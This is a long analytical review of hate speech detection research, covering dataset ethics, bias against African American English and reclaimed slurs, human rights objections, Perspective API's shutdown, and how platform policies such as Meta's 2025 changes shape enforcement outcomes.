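Readers also cannot easily reconstruct how Wong applied the scale. Under principle 2, systems earned partial credit for recruiting annotators from a relevant cultural or linguistic background, which Wong contrasts with anonymous crowdsourcing. Yet Wong rated the dataset by Davidson and colleagues, which the appendix lists as crowdsourced, as partly meeting the principle, and the Indonesian dataset, which had 30 manually recruited annotators, as not meeting it. There may be good reasons for both ratings, but readers have to contact Wong for the supporting evidence. Wong describes the ratings as subjective and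 invites others to repeat the exercise. A second rater would have helped by allowing a check of agreement, which NLP researchers routinely do before relying on labels for tweets.

Crowdsourcing can also be justified. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, argue that the right group of annotators depends on the purpose of the dataset. A small group is easier to train when everyone is supposed to apply one fixed rule, but a large crowd is better for recording how people's opinions differ, as long as it is diverse. Researchers can only check its diversity if they know who is in it.

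### Newer datasets

Wang and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets in 36 languages, including ones from 2023 to early 2025. Only 14 of the papers stated that an ethics board had approved or exempted the research. Another 27 discussed ethical questions without mentioning a review. The researchers reported nothing about the annotators' demographics for 78 of the datasets, and they reported the annotators' earlier experience with the subject, social media or online abuse for only seven. Nine papers discussed the well-being of the people involved, including mental health support for annotators.

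These numbers support Wong's general picture, though the two reviews aren't independent because they share many early datasets. Wang and colleagues note that a paper may not mention an ethics review that did take place. They noticed an improvement, with most of the more recent papers addressing ethics at least in part, but they don't give yearly figures.

Some recent datasets come with much more information than most in Wong's sample. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) reports an exemption from an ethics board and describes five annotators from Tunisia, Egypt, Jordan and Qatar, who met regularly to discuss difficult cases. Annotators for *AfriHate* (2025), a collection in 15 African languages, earned more than the minimum wage, and their demographic details were shared only with their consent.

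A dataset can be well documented even if affected communities had no part in making it. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) gives its annotators' ages, regions, professions and, for some tasks, genders. All five were researchers with backgrounds in computing or language technology. A charity could learn from these details who labelled the data, but it might also conclude that nobody had asked the people it represents. The annotators may belong to groups that hate speech targets, but their profiles don't describe any outside community sharing in the decisions.

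### Did weak ethics keep users away?

Wong acknowledges that the audit "cannot determine why there is a lack of engagement". It measures how researchers worked, but not how often anyone outside research used the results. Apart from the two policy citations for Davidson and colleagues, Wong gives no figures for use, so we can't tell whether systems with better ratings had more users.

The systems did worst on accountability, but this result is of little help here because almost all of them got the same rating. Poor accountability could explain why hardly any of them are used. But they also share other features, such as definitions of hate speech that match no platform's rules, and we can't separate the two explanations using the audit.

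CONAN is probably the best case for Wong's view. Chung, its lead author, later worked on the tool that non-governmental organisations used against anti-Muslim posts on Twitter, and Rizwan and colleagues report high praise for the tool's counterspeech feature. This fits Wong's view, but it is only one case. CONAN also got the lowest possible rating on principles 3 and 6, so if ethical practice led to the tool's use, the reason was more likely cooperation with outside organisations than compliance with the whole list. The influence could also run the other way, because an organisation that already wants a tool is more likely both to help build it and to use it afterwards.

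Platforms don't fit the theory well, because they use detectors that would do badly on several of the eight principles. Wong notes that companies such as X and Facebook remove posts with detectors they developed themselves, and criticises these detectors as opaque and as failing the communities they should protect. Weak ethical practice may deter a charity, which depends on the trust of the people it serves, but it doesn't seem to deter a platform much.

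Careful researchers may even reduce the use of their own work. *AfriHate* asks others not to use models built on its data for automated removal, and wants native or near-native speakers to supervise any deployed system. Wang and colleagues found several teams that did not release their datasets because they feared misuse. If a platform passes over *AfriHate* because it wants to delete posts without human review, that is the outcome the researchers intended, so low uptake is a poor measure of social benefit in such cases.

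A fair test of Wong's claim would compare datasets that are similar in language, age, size and accuracy, but differ in how closely the researchers followed the principles. Several people would rate how closely each dataset's researchers had done so, without knowing which datasets had found users. Other researchers would ask charities, regulators and platforms which datasets or detectors they had tried, which they had kept and why they had rejected the rest. They would also need to record whether an outside organisation had originally asked for the tool, to avoid mistaking existing demand for the effect of good practice.

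An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly offer each charity one of two equally accurate detectors. One would come with the usual paper. People from the affected community would have helped to design the other, which would come with a full description of the data and someone to contact about mistakes. After six months, the researchers could check which detector more charities were still using, and ask the people those charities serve whether it had helped.

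## The view that detectors can harm the people they are meant to protect

Wong, like Parker and Ruths, treats low uptake as a failure. Other critics do not want more uptake until researchers have dealt with the harm detectors can do. Suppose outsiders insult Veldanians as "veldos", and some Veldanians have reclaimed the word, using it among themselves with affection or pride. One of them posts "Lunch with my veldos, best people in town". A platform's detector removes this post but leaves up "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés", which contains no slur. This silences a Veldanian without protecting anyone, and wider use of the detector would silence more of them.

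Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber gave an early warning of this harm in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They tested five datasets, including the field's most cited one, which Davidson and Weber had helped create two years earlier. They advised against using any of the five to act on real posts because they expected this to discriminate against African Americans.

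### How a dialect comes to look hateful

Most of the early evidence concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Many but not all African Americans speak it, as do some other people. Detectors are biased against it because of the ordinary way datasets are built, not because any researcher set out to penalise it.

The problem starts with the search for tweets behind the 2017 dataset, which used terms from a lexicon. Twitter users wrote some of these terms far more often than others, and some of the frequent ones were common in African American English, so the sample overrepresented that dialect. A search for "veldo" would likewise return ordinary messages, such as lunch plans, along with insults.

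Annotators then judge each tweet, usually without knowing who wrote it or to whom. Someone who has only heard "veldo" as an insult will probably label the lunch post offensive. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they were told that it was in African American English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe a later study by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

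The detector learns to give "veldos" a high weight because most posts that contain it are labeled offensive. It may also give some weight to harmless spellings and phrases that often appear in the same posts, so a Veldanian can get a high score without using the word. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) reports a pattern that could have this effect. In a large dataset by Founta and colleagues, two topics were especially common in abusive tweets, and one of them was strongly associated with African American English.

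The usual test won't reveal the mistake, because the held-out posts were collected with the same search and labeled by the same annotators. A detector that flags the lunch post therefore matches its label and is scored as correct.

### Comparing tweets in two dialects

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a bag-of-words classifier on each of the five datasets. Blodgett and colleagues had already collected 59.2 million tweets and used census data on where they came from to estimate which groups' language each tweet resembled. From this collection, Davidson and colleagues took 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was mostly associated with Black Americans, and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly associated with white Americans. They ran each classifier on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group.

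| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
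| Founta and others (2018) | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and others (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The only exceptions were two labels for racism, which the classifiers hardly ever applied to either group. Choosing annotators who care about discrimination was evidently not enough to prevent the bias. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled Waseem's dataset, but the classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

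Nobody had labelled the tweets, so these percentages are not error rates. If black-aligned tweets did contain more abuse, part of the gap would be correct. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison among tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps remained, though they were generally smaller and a few reversed. Among tweets with the word "bitch", the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones. The gap reversed among tweets with the n-word spelled with a final "a", where the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. Differences in vocabulary seem to explain only some of the original gap.

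Sap and colleagues found a gap of similar size. Models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American. Both studies tested detectors of their time, so their ratios can't be assumed to hold for current language models.

### Reclaimed slurs and newer models

Commercial moderation services make related mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them in early 2025, including OpenAI's and Amazon's, using over five million queries. It then examined 928 texts that the services had wrongly flagged, according to the benchmarks' labels. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% to 27% of these errors, depending on the service, dialect for 1% to 7%, and reclaimed language for up to 10%. Because these are shares of the errors,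 they partly reflect how often such texts occur in the two benchmarks used.

Recent evidence about dialect alone is more limited. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. The models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American texts, and often scored such texts below mainstream English ones. This suggests that the bias is not confined to old Twitter classifiers, but the study did not test hate speech detection.

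*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems based on language models on 300 posts that contained the n-word, an anti-gay slur or a misogynistic one. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with those judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between -0.10 and 0.30 overall, where 0 means chance-level agreement. For the n-word, nearly all scored below zero. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been right for about 59% of the posts, and only two systems did better, both with definitions added to the prompt. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

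The test disadvantaged the models in ways these numbers don't show. The community members had to assume that the author belonged to their group, which makes a reclaimed reading more likely, while the basic prompt gave the models no surrounding context. The community members also often disagreed with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the judgements from 21 people, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 for the misogynistic slur, 0.15 for the anti-gay one and 0.06 for the n-word. The majority label therefore depends heavily on who took part, and another Black annotator might not have matched it much better than the models did.

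The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) are also from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 may detect tone much better. In the lunch post, "my" and "best people" are good hints about how it is meant. But if a post consists only of "typical veldo", even a Veldanian would want to know who wrote it before judging its tone.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to supply this missing information by training a model to estimate whether a post's author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. On Italian and Spanish posts, their system did about as well as a strong detector without the estimate. Even if the estimate had helped, a platform would have had to guess whether users were LGBTQ+ to treat their posts fairly. Many of those users might find that worse than having a post wrongly removed.

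### Why standard NLP methods suit hate speech badly

Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* that such problems stem from methods that researchers borrowed from other NLP tasks without asking whether they suited hate speech detection.

The label that most annotators choose becomes the "ground truth", but even complete agreement doesn't show that the label is correct. If three annotators all think that cats are better than dogs, we have learned only what those annotators think. Three people who have never met a Veldanian could likewise agree about the café post and still be wrong.

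Researchers also assume that a post's text alone shows whether it is hateful, and that later posts will resemble the training data, although slang soon goes out of date. A detector can get a good benchmark score just by recognising frequent words.

Fortuna and colleagues want researchers to specify which group, place and culture a dataset is for. Annotators would rate several aspects of a post on scales instead of voting on a single label. The model would also get information about the conversation and the history behind it. They also ask who should be held accountable for a detector's mistakes and how to compensate the people affected.

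They conclude that the models of 2022 could not detect hate speech without significant risk to minorities. That is plausible for automatic removal, but their position paper doesn't compare detectors with the alternatives. It leaves open whether a detector would do more harm than no detector if a well-informed person checked its flags. Keeping several opinions about each post also postpones the platform's decision. A platform that knows 40% of Veldanian annotators find a post hateful must still choose whether to leave it up or act on it.

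### Two rights and six questions

*Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) describes the choice in terms of human rights. Removing the lunch post restricts a Veldanian's freedom of expression, while leaving the café post up can harm Veldanians' dignity and equality. A platform cannot avoid this conflict by choosing a cautious setting, because reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

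International law gives some guidance on which speech to prohibit. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". Governments can misuse such a broad phrase, so experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in 2012, which lists six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime.

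| Factor | A question about the café post | Can a detector tell from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Have people recently attacked Veldanians? | No |
| Speaker | Did a minister write it, or a teenager? | Seldom |
| Intent | Did the author want readers to act against Veldanians? | Only from hints |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative is the wording? | Largely |
| Extent | How many people could see it? | No |
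| Likelihood of harm | Would readers probably act on it, and how soon? | No |

A detector that reads only the post can therefore assess one factor reasonably well. A platform could add information about some of the other factors, such as the number of views or the author's position, but most research has not designed detectors to use it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* found that 20 of 42 dataset papers mentioned intent to annotators, and only 15 gave them any context for judging it. Of 168 papers on detection methods, 16 used information about the post's author.

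This is a strong objection to letting a detector decide whether somebody has committed a crime. It is a weaker objection to using one to enforce a platform's own rules, which can forbid the café post no matter who wrote it. The Rabat plan also distinguishes between speech that deserves criminal punishment, speech that may justify a civil claim, and speech that is intolerant but warrants no legal sanction. The single label "hateful" covers all three, although they call for different responses.

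### Filtering before publication

In *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem* (2020), Emma Llansó, a specialist in free expression, objects to automatic filtering even when it is accurate. Prior restraint means preventing speech from being published, rather than penalising unlawful speech afterwards, and human rights law is especially strict about it. A filter that checks posts before they appear makes everyone ask permission to speak, including people nobody suspects of anything. It also hides its mistakes, since other users can't protest about a blocked post they never saw. Better software would block fewer harmless posts, but every post would still need approval.

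The objection is weaker against a detector that sends published posts to a moderator, although that detector also scans every post. People can see the café post while it waits for review. This may be tolerable on an ordinary day but dangerous during a riot, so a rule against all filtering would be hard to defend with Llansó's argument alone.

### When governments use detectors

Governments can use the same software to watch people. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe HaterNet, which Spain's national office against hate crimes used to identify hate speech on Twitter and monitor how it changed. Software that finds hateful posts can usually also find who wrote them, even if an office needs only totals to learn whether hatred of Veldanians is growing. In Finland, automated monitoring caused a backlash even though it covered election candidates, who had chosen public life.

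The consequences are more serious when officials use people's posts to make decisions about them. In April 2025, US Citizenship and Immigration Services announced that it would consider antisemitic activity on social media as a ground for refusing immigration benefits, such as permanent residence. The announcement did not mention automated detection. A month earlier, Axios had reported, citing State Department officials, that the department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts. The Axios report is evidence of AI in screening, but it does not confirm that officials used a hate speech detector, or any research from this field, to decide a case.

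People who fear automated screening may stop posting, and a count of wrongly flagged posts would miss this. According to *False Hopes in Automated Abuse Detection* (Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui, 2023), the most obvious effect of such screening on marginalised groups is that people limit what they do online when they know software is watching them.

### Whose idea of protection

Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui also question the laws and categories that detectors apply. Their critique is decolonial, meaning they look for ways institutions still reflect the power relations of colonial rule. They point out that ancient laws on the treatment of enslaved people probably protected the enslavers' interests, and warn that modern rules can also serve people other than those they are supposed to protect.

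Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui mainly criticise the assumption that discrimination is symmetrical. Equality laws usually list grounds such as ethnicity or gender without naming the groups that suffer most. Under such a rule, "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés" and a Veldanian's angry reply, "Keep the locals out of ours", look like the same offence, even if every café in town has turned Veldanians away and no local has ever been refused a table. People outside the listed grounds may get no protection, and Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui give asylum seekers and sex workers as examples.

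Listing the grounds separately also makes it easy to overlook hatred based on a combination of them. A detector may learn to detect some forms of racism and sexism but miss the stereotype of the "angry Black woman", which targets Black women specifically.

A rule that protected named groups instead would require someone to decide which groups qualify in each country and when they no longer need protection, and a government could put its own supporters on the list. The paper gives arguments and examples but does not measure how often symmetrical rules lead to unfair removals. The doubts it raises about large language models rest partly on early experiments with GPT-3, a model from 2020. Still, a more capable model would not remove the objection to symmetrical rules, because it would apply an unfair rule more consistently.

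### What happens without detectors

Defenders of detection reply that hate speech also silences people. Veldanians who receive threats whenever they post may leave a platform even if it has never removed their posts. Kiritchenko and colleagues regard equality and free speech as partly the same cause, since a minority needs some protection before it can speak at all. Weak moderation can also do harm beyond silencing people. Sabadin and colleagues cite an Amnesty International report that Meta's systems failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms spread such posts further.

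Human moderators would not necessarily be fairer. They see the same posts with little more context, and Hartmann and colleagues cite research that found systematic stereotyping among moderators. The work also harms the people who do it. Companies often outsource it to poorer countries, where moderators read distressing posts all day for as little as $1.80 an hour, and many suffer from serious mental health problems. Annotators read similar material to train the software. A detector that removes the clearest cases could spare both groups some of this material, although Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui note that partly automated systems still depend on such workers.

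Another reply is that bias in software can at least be measured. A researcher can run the same 10,000 posts through a detector before and after a change, which is hardly possible with a moderator. Hartmann and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences. All five services tended to give higher scores to sentences about LGBTQ+ people, but OpenAI's showed the least bias overall. This difference between services suggests that some of the bias is avoidable. Kiritchenko and colleagues report that adding harmless sentences about a group to the training data somewhat reduces such errors.

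Measured improvement can be misleading, however. Chance and Chang added an exemption for reclaimed language to the policy of one system, ShieldGemma, and its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its violation scores fell for derogatory posts too, by an average of 0.06, against 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Much of the gain came from treating both kinds of post more leniently, which could leave more real abuse online.

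Sabadin and colleagues recommend reporting, for every language, how often a detector flags harmless posts and how often it misses hateful ones. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmless posts that resemble hate and on hateful posts without slurs or insults. In Arabic, a keyword list missed all of the hateful posts, so its low rate of flagging harmless ones (4.3%) was not a sign of fairness. Larger models were much better at telling the two kinds of post apart in nine of the languages, but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety software, and the language models in the test were designed to screen requests to chatbots, so the exact figures are weak evidence about deployed hate speech detectors. But the results do show that detection can improve on average without improving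 for some of the people who need it.

Small tests can also make a gap look larger than it is. The same researchers calculated that if a detector had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 posts per language would show a difference of about nine percentage points between the best and worst results through chance alone.

### Notice, appeal and milder responses

Since every detector will make mistakes, much of this literature deals with what should happen after a detector flags a post. The Santa Clara Principles, minimum standards written by academics and civil society organisations, call on platforms to publish information about their moderation, give users a reason for each removal and offer a meaningful appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms to explain their decisions to the users affected. All but the smallest platforms must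 also let those users complain, and may not decide the complaints by software alone.

The person who wrote the lunch post could then learn that "veldos" was the problem and explain it to somebody who can restore the post. But appeals put the work on the person whose post was wrongly removed. If the detector misclassifies Veldanians' posts more often than other people's, they will also have to appeal more often, and some will give up. Appeals are therefore most useful if the platform also counts the successful ones by language and topic and corrects the detector. People who report the café post also need a way to challenge a decision to leave it up.

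Milder responses reduce the harm done by each mistake. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe quarantining, in which the platform hides a suspicious post behind a warning and lets each recipient decide whether to read it. A platform can also ask authors to reconsider before they post. In the online game *League of Legends*, abusive conversations became less common after chat with the opposing team was turned off by default. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* suggests asking users about their purpose when they post, which would give moderators some evidence of intent. However, people can lie about their purpose, and a warning on every mention of "veldos" would itself soon become insulting.

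These measures all deal with one post at a time, while a human rights impact assessment covers a whole system's effects on different groups. The timing of an assessment matters. Facebook commissioned one on Myanmar, which concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence there. By then the violence had already taken place. Before a platform launches in a new country, assessors could check whether its detectors work in the local languages, whether anyone who speaks those languages will handle appeals, and who could be in danger if either answer is no.

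## The view that research has been used and platforms decide its effect

Companies, charities and police can use detectors without that use appearing in Overton, and good evidence suggests that organisations have used such software heavily for years. If so, its effect may depend mostly on the few companies that decide where to apply it, when to switch it off and who can check the results.

The clearest example is Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. An API lets one program use another, so a publisher's website could send Perspective a comment and get back a score. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

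### How Perspective scored comments

Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, explains that the model learned from hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers. It scored each new comment by its similarity to those the reviewers had called "toxic". Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

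Toxicity is not the same as hate speech. "This article is stupid rubbish" is rude but attacks no group. "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés" attacks a group but might get a low toxicity score because it contains no rude words. Perspective also offered a separate score for attacks on someone's identity, which is closer to hate speech.

Publishers decided how to use Perspective's scores. At the New York Times, a team read about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about 10% of its articles to comments. The paper then built a tool that used Perspective to sort the queue and approve the comments most likely to pass. Jigsaw reported the following effects in 2021.

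| User | What it did with the scores | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Sorted comments for moderators | About a third more articles open to comments |
| FACEIT, a gaming platform | Warned or banned players, who could appeal to a person | 20% fewer toxic messages |
| Cofina, a Portuguese media company | Moderated comments on sports and financial news | 60% less human moderation |
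| Coral, comment software tested with the publisher McClatchy | Let writers reconsider before posting | 40% of users changed their comment |

Perspective also had close links to published research. It grew out of a project with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and Jigsaw released many of its datasets, including about 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments. The team also described Charformer, the multilingual model behind the service, in a paper. Facebook likewise wrote in 2020 that it was using XLM-R, a multilingual model published by its own researchers, to find hate speech. Wong later tried the same model on tweets from New Zealand.

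These examples show that published NLP research reaches platforms, but much of it came from the companies' own staff. They are weaker evidence that platforms use detectors built at universities, the work that Wong, like Parker and Ruths, mostly has in mind.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons: advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind, and Jigsaw wants to work on new problems. Jigsaw offers publishers no direct help in moving to another service.

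### How researchers came to depend on it

The closure also affects researchers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a detector or compared it with others, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to remove toxic text from language models' training data. The other 18 were critiques.

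That last use is a kind of impact that neither Wong nor Parker and Ruths counted. Google is among the developers that reported filtering training data this way, so a detector made for comment sections has influenced what some chatbots learned. That influence may not have been good, because Perspective flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and a filter based on it removes more of that language from the training data.

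Researchers chose Perspective because it was free and fast, and kept choosing it partly because earlier papers had used it. But they couldn't control it, and Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers that researchers could cite. When other researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a popular set of opening phrases for testing whether language models produce abuse, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The new scores also altered the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark, although neither the prompts nor the language models had changed.

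The scores were also easy to misread. A score of 0.7 does not mean that a comment has a 70% chance of being toxic, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that on this dataset 70% of comments scoring 0.7 really were toxic. On a website where only 1% of comments are toxic, the odds start at 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (1 / 99) ≈ 0.024, or a probability of about 2.3%

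This assumes that toxic and harmless comments on the website resemble those in the dataset. Many researchers still picked a cut-off such as 0.7, treated every comment that scored above it as toxic, and often didn't report the cut-off.

Hartmann and colleagues are most worried about circular evaluation. Some researchers trained models on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to evaluate them. If Perspective wrongly flags "Lunch with my veldos", a model that also flags it scores higher than one that doesn't.

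The paper concludes that researchers should own their measuring tools, and it lists ten requirements for a replacement. The replacement should have numbered versions, separate results for each language, and scores that reflect how much people agree about a comment. It should also account for who is speaking and to whom. Affected communities should help define what it measures, and several institutions should fund it so that it survives if one withdraws. According to the paper, no available classifier both has a clear definition of what it measures and lets researchers repeat a measurement exactly.

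Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They want Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines, and they ask three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. One precedent is Dynabench, a benchmarking project that began inside Meta and moved to a non-profit consortium in 2022.

The proposal is sensible but hard to carry out. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate its cost, and they acknowledge that information about speakers and targets would create new privacy risks for the people a detector should protect. They also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it. Its closed competitors may be worse.

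### Police, a regulator and football

A British dashboard is a clear exception to Wong's claim that policy makers and non-profits have hardly engaged with detection research. HateLab, a research group at Cardiff University, built the dashboard, which uses machine learning to find online hate speech in real time. According to Cardiff University's *HateLab*, the national police hub for online hate crime adopted it in 2019 and used it to write intelligence reports for police, civil servants and members of parliament. Other users included Welsh government staff, a counter-terrorism unit and a London charity that supports LGBTQ+ victims of violence.

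Before the dashboard was introduced, irrelevant posts had swamped staff during major events. The hub's director wrote that the dashboard had transformed how staff monitored hate, and estimated that HateLab's services had saved about £500,000. *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle online hate*, an account by UKRI, the UK's public research funder, says that partners including the police hub and the charity helped to build and test the tool. This is close to what Wong recommends, and to what Parker and Ruths recommend.

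But Cardiff wrote its account for a national assessment that rewards universities for showing impact, so it had an incentive to present the work favourably. The national policing adviser on hate crime had also been an investigator on two of the projects, so the police were partly judging a tool they had helped to develop. The most impressive policy citations in the account, 25 in the Welsh government's plan for tackling hate crime, refer to the Cardiff team's survey of hate crime and interviews with victims rather than to its work on detection.

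Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, used a detector to measure abuse. Its report *Crossing the line* (2022) describes how the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, built a model to find abuse in 2.3 million tweets aimed at Premier League footballers. The model labelled nearly 60,000 of them (2.6%) abusive, and half of the abuse was aimed at twelve players. About 8.6% of the abusive tweets targeted a characteristic such as race or gender, which would make roughly 5,000 tweets hate speech.

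Experts also read a random sample of 3,000 tweets and found 3.5% abusive. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap between the model's estimate and the experts' figure, so the model probably missed some abuse. Ofcom still got a usable estimate, and the manual sample let readers judge it, a check that Wong's New Zealand study lacked.

Football has since become a large user of automated detection. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, monitors the public accounts of players, teams and officials at its tournaments. Its service reports posts that break a platform's rules and, if the account's owner agrees, automatically hides abusive replies. During the group stage of the 2026 World Cup, it scanned 6 million posts and comments and sent 225,000 to human reviewers, who confirmed 89,000, or about 40%, as abusive (FIFA, 2026). That would be poor precision for automatic removal, but the filtering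 is useful to reviewers, who would otherwise face all 6 million.

FIFA (2026) reports that it had passed more than 1,000 serious threats to the police and other authorities by the day before the final. The service is good evidence that some targets of abuse, or at least their employers, want detection. It is weaker evidence that research has been used, because FIFA's account doesn't connect the software with any published work.

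### The proactive rate and the hate that remains

Large platforms have the most posts and the most power over them, but their success is hard to judge from the figures they publish. For years, Facebook's most quoted figure was the proactive rate, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines as the share of hateful posts the company acted on that it had found before any user reported them. According to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*, this rate rose from 24% when the company began publishing its reports to 95% in the second quarter of 2020.

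The proactive rate leaves out every hateful post that stays up, so a rate of 95% does not mean that Facebook removes 95% of hate speech. In a hypothetical example, three platforms each carry 10,000 hateful posts.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed after software found them | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Removed after users reported them | 20 | 5 | 1,620 |
| Total removed | 400 | 385 | 2,000 |
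| Proactive rate | 95% | 98.7% | 19% |
| Share of all hateful posts removed | 4% | 3.9% | 20% |

Platform C removes five times as much hate as Platform A but has by far the worst proactive rate, because it also acts on its users' reports. Platform B has the best rate only because it ignores more reports.

Internal documents suggest that Facebook was much like Platform A. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the documents, and the Wall Street Journal reported on them in October 2021. In March that year, Facebook staff had estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform. Two years earlier, a senior engineer had estimated 2%.

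Facebook replied that removals were the wrong measure because it also shows some posts to fewer people. It preferred prevalence, which it defines as the share of all views that are of hate speech. By its own estimate, this had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 0.05%. This is a fair point because a hateful post that nobody sees does little harm. However, 0.05% of views on a platform with billions of users is still a great deal of hate, and it may be concentrated on a few groups, whose members could see far more of it than the average suggests.

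### When Meta changed its rules

A platform can quickly change what its detectors achieve by rewriting its policy, as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did in January 2025. It renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct" and changed what the policy covered. Schneider's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025) compared the two versions and found that the new one no longer mentioned the offline violence that online hate can cause. The new version also explicitly allowed users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reports that Meta also began allowing arguments that women should not hold certain military, police and teaching jobs.

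Meta also changed how it enforced its remaining rules. Its software would keep searching for the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, but the company would generally wait for users to report less severe ones. Meta's policy still forbids a post saying "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés", but the post could now stay up until somebody reports it, even if Meta has a detector that would recognise it immediately.

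Meta's policy changes reduced removals. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives the same number for Facebook and Instagram together. Whichever scope is correct, the drop was large, and neither worse detectors nor less ethical dataset design is a plausible reason for it. This is probably the best evidence that company policy can matter more than anything researchers do.

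Meta said it wanted to make fewer mistakes, and digital rights advocates partly sympathised. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many errors, including the removal of LGBTQ+ content, although it later criticised the new hate speech rules. So the quality of detectors did matter, if only because their mistakes helped Meta justify using them less.

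In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. But a company can reduce mistakes by removing fewer posts. If it removes 1,000 posts and 10% of the removals are wrong, it makes 100 mistakes. If it removes 500 at the same error rate, it makes 50 mistakes but also leaves up 450 posts that it would have been right to remove.

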